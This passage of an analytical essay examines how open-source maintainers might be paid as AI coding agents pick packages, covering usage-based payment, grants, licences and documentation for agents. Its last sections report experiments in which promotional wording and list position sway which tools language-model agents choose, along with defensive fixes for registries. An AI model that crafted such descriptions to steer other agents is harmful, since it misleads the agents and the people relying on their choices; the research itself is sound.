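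Any scheme that pays by use also gives authors a reason to fake it. Shen and Sood inflated the download counts of thousands of packages with a script, and an author could easily do the same for one. Honest mistakes can also inflate counts. Glasswings' *Open source devs consider making hogs pay for every download* (2026) describes a department store whose 60 developers generated more traffic than cable modem users worldwide, because misconfigured builds bypassed the company's own stored copies of packages. Under payment by download, that mistake would have moved money to whichever packages the store used.

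The AI companies' own records of package use would be harder to fake than registry downloads, since running an agent costs money. The companies could make cheating unprofitable by dividing each subscriber's contribution only among the packages that subscriber's agent used. If $10 of a $200 subscription went to maintainers, someone who subscribed to inflate their own package's use would spend $200 to collect at most $10. This method would also help honest newcomers, because a single customer who built a small program around a new package might bring its maintainer several dollars.

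In Google's *Community feedback* (2026), some maintainers advised companies not to pay by numbers that people can easily manipulate, such as the number of proposed changes, and suggested paying per report instead. A developer whose package has no users could write a report as well as anyone, but somebody would have to read it and decide whether the work deserved payment.

### What companies paid for in 2026

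No AI company appears to have adopted the Spotify scheme by early December 2026. The closest equivalent is a service that charges companies for heavy use of Open VSX, a registry of code editor extensions run by the non-profit Eclipse Foundation. The foundation launched the service in April with Amazon Web Services, Google and the AI code editor Cursor as its first customers, as Loungou (2026) announced in *Eclipse Foundation Launches Open VSX Managed Registry*. The price depends on how many requests per second a customer makes, and the foundation says that a developer with agents can put as much load on the registry as dozens of developers without them.

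These companies are therefore paying for usage that agents help generate, but the money goes towards servers, security and staff. The announcement mentions no payment to the registry's 8,000 extension publishers. Newcomers benefit indirectly because publishing remains free. Mike Milinkovich, the foundation's director, told the podcast Open Source Security (2026) that the foundation would never charge developers to download an extension. The large companies in OpenSSF's *Sustainable Package Registries* (2026), published in September, likewise committed to funding registries rather than maintainers.

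*Nobody pays for open source. We can force them to* (2026), an essay by a former npm employee, proposes extending the idea by having registries charge companies for supplying packages and automatically pass a share of the money to the people who write them. This would avoid having to persuade each AI company separately, but dividing the money by use would favour incumbents, as the Spotify scheme would.

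An earlier business, Tidelift, collected subscriptions from companies and paid the maintainers of packages those companies relied on. *Software Needs To Be More Expensive* (blog.glyph.im, 2024) says most of these maintainers received a "sub-hobbyist amount of money" and that even setting up the payments was a great hassle.

Pkg Stats' *x402-npm* describes a small experiment, a replacement for the npm command that pays a package's author in a digital currency when the package is installed. An agent with a wallet could then pay for its own use. But if an unknown author charges a price, the agent has one more reason to install a free rival. Fable 5 built its own login system when the alternative required an account, and a required payment could likewise lead an agent to avoid a package.

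AI companies do give maintainers free access to their products. Anthropic will give up to 10,000 people six free months of Claude, according to Willison (2026) in *Free Claude Max for (large project) open source maintainers*. At list price, that would be worth $12 million if every place were filled. A week later OpenAI made a comparable offer. On its application form, which Willison (2026) quotes in *Codex for Open Source*, applicants give stars or downloads, or explain why the project matters, so an author without users can only try to explain.

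### Grants, sponsors and licences

Grants and sponsorship don't fall when users switch to agents, so they count towards the 84 percent that has to be independent of use. But they reach new projects only if funders can find those projects.

Companies that fund open source usually start with the software they already run. CodeRabbit's *We are committed to supporting open source* promises $1 million in sponsorships and names the established JavaScript tools pnpm and Biome among the projects the code-review company relies on. This is a sensible way for a company to protect its dependencies, but a package can't qualify until the company depends on it. Sentry, which makes error-tracking software, raised its yearly open-source budget from $750,000 to $1 million and splits it between maintainers and foundations, as Miricioiu (2026) reports in *We just gave a million dollars to Open Source maintainers*.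 Foundations can at least consider packages that the donor company doesn't use.

Small grants made on personal judgement come closest to funding a launch. *OSS Grants* (2025), a page under the user name of Vercel's Guillermo Rauch, lists 35 grants of $1,000. The programme had a second round in September 2026. The reasons given for the grants are a few words long, such as "Postgres tooling for agents" or "Great design eng libraries for sound & animation". A project with no users could win a grant, provided that Rauch or somebody he listens to has seen it. Its author would have to reach one well-connected person instead of users, which is easier for some authors than for others.

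A thousand dollars is also more than most maintainers get. Slashdot's *Is It Time For Open Source to Start Charging For Access?* cites a 2024 Tidelift survey in which 60 percent of maintainers were unpaid, and only 26 percent of the paid ones earned more than $1,000 a year. For an author deciding whether to spend her evenings on a package, a small grant before launch may matter more than a larger payment that depends on success. A funder could award such grants by lottery among projects that pass a basic check. Authors would not need connections, but the funder would waste more money on projects that fail.

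Public money could do the same on a larger scale. Whitacre calls Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund the best example of paying for open source through taxes, and quotes the developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who doubts that voluntary payments will ever reach a level people accept as enough. But a public fund for critical infrastructure will favour projects that are already critical, so new ones would need a separate budget.

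Licence fees are least suited to new packages. The former npm employee's essay describes how Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis restricted their licences and soon faced free forks backed by other companies. Nobody would bother to fork an unknown package over its licence, but users don't have to pay for it while a free alternative exists. Even well-known projects struggle to collect small sums. *The .NET OSS Relicensing Panic Is an Incentives Problem* (2026) describes developers who would rather build their own system for packaging and distributing the code than get their employer to approve a fee of $20 a month.

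Some maintainers instead sell products and services that go with the package. In *The “Open Core” Model for Sustainable OSS Development in .NET* (2026), Jeremy D. Miller says that his company's main libraries will stay free while it sells support, a commercial tool and "AI Skills", which are instructions that coding agents can load. The skills give the company something to sell to customers who work through agents. A new author could do the same, but people rarely pay for better instructions for a package they haven't decided to use.

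### Documentation for agents

An author can also try to help agents find her package and use it correctly. One common method is llms.txt, a plain text file on a website that lists the important documentation pages in a form language models can read easily. Another is a documentation server, which an agent can query for a package's current manual. Some authors put instructions for agents inside the package.

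There is good evidence that documentation improves how agents use a package. *Understanding and Mitigating Library-Related Issues in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested five models on 300 tasks, with and without a system that retrieved library documentation and checked the resulting code. With the system, errors typical of outdated commands fell from 102 to 40 for a Mistral model and from 91 to 48 for Llama 3. The checking probably accounts for part of the improvement. Documentation should help a new package more than these figures suggest, because a model has no earlier knowledge of it from training.

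These methods do much less to get a package chosen. An agent sees the instructions inside a package only after downloading it, and usually asks a documentation server about a package it can already name. A server would help with discovery only if the agent described a task and the server suggested packages for it.

Agents also don't always examine a package thoroughly. In *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?*, GPT-5.6 Luna at low effort mostly looked at file listings and documentation, and it often concluded too early that the library couldn't do something. An author can reduce that risk by stating what her package does at the top of the first page.

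Writing for agents can also reduce the number of people who read a project's documentation. Wathan disclosed Tailwind's losses in reply to a proposal for documentation formatted for language models, which he objected would send even fewer people to the pages where they learned about his paid products. The author of a new package has fewer visitors to lose, so she has less reason to hesitate, and she might even hope to be paid for the text. *AI search should sustain open source, not just index it* argues that AI companies should pay to search open-source documentation, as OpenAI pays some news publishers. AI companies are unlikely to negotiate with the owner of one small manual, but a website that hosts thousands could negotiate for all of them and share the proceeds.

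### How wording and order change an agent's choice

Registry search is more promising for discovery because it can show an agent packages it has never encountered. It also gives package authors a reason to exaggerate. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models a request and descriptions of two tools, such as weather services, and made them call one. The descriptions differed in one respect, and each pair appeared in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of praise added to a tool's chance of being picked.

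| Praise added to the description | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives ("world-class") | +31 | +39 |
| Popularity with other developers | +18 | +16 |
| Approval by well-known experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promises about delighted users | +6 | +4 |
| All four | +44 | +43 |

On the kinds of task that Wang had kept back for a final test, only the combination of all four had an effect that remained statistically significant after correction. A specific, verifiable claim, such as the resolution of a weather forecast, worked about as well as a superlative. That is encouraging for an honest newcomer, who can say from the first day what her package does but can't truthfully call it popular. However, the models couldn't check either kind of claim, so a dishonest rival could invent both.

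*Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found similar effects from adding a usage example or a claim that the tool was actively maintained. Both experiments are about tools that an agent calls, which it has to choose almost entirely by their descriptions. With packages, an agent may remember the famous ones, look at the code or run a test, so wording probably matters less. Neither experiment tests whether an llms.txt file makes agents install a package more often. A researcher could test this by publishing several new packages, adding the file to half of them, and giving agents tasks that any of the packages could do.

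Position in the list mattered even more than praise. When two descriptions were identical, both OpenAI models picked the first about 86 percent of the time. If a registry listed packages by downloads, an equally good newcomer in second place would get 14 percent of the choices, about a sixth of the incumbent's number. That is nearly as severe as the tenfold handicap in the earlier illustration, and it would arise even if agents had no preference for old packages. In a less rigorous test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured second place instead, so a list that hurts a newcomer with one agent could help it with another.

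Praise can also lead an agent to choose a tool that can't do the task. When one tool's numerical limit was too small for the task (for example, a 5-megabyte limit for a 300-megabyte file), praise raised the smaller model's chance of picking it from 16 to 51 percent. Praise never got either model to pick a tool that covered the wrong region or language. An agent that runs its program would probably detect a package that fails outright, but it might miss one that is slow or insecure.

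Wang recommends that registries randomise the order of results, hide promotional text from agents and list each tool's limits in separate fields. The smaller model picked the capable tool 88 percent of the time when it had these fields and no promotional text, compared with 49 percent when it read ordinary descriptions that promoted the weaker tool. A "Sponsored" label reduced the advantage of promotional text for four of five models, while a warning in the agent's instructions helped with only one.

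Of these changes, random order helps a newcomer most, as long as the registry doesn't first cut the list to the most downloaded packages. Separate fields also let her compete on what her package can do, though they would help her less if one of them were the number of downloads.
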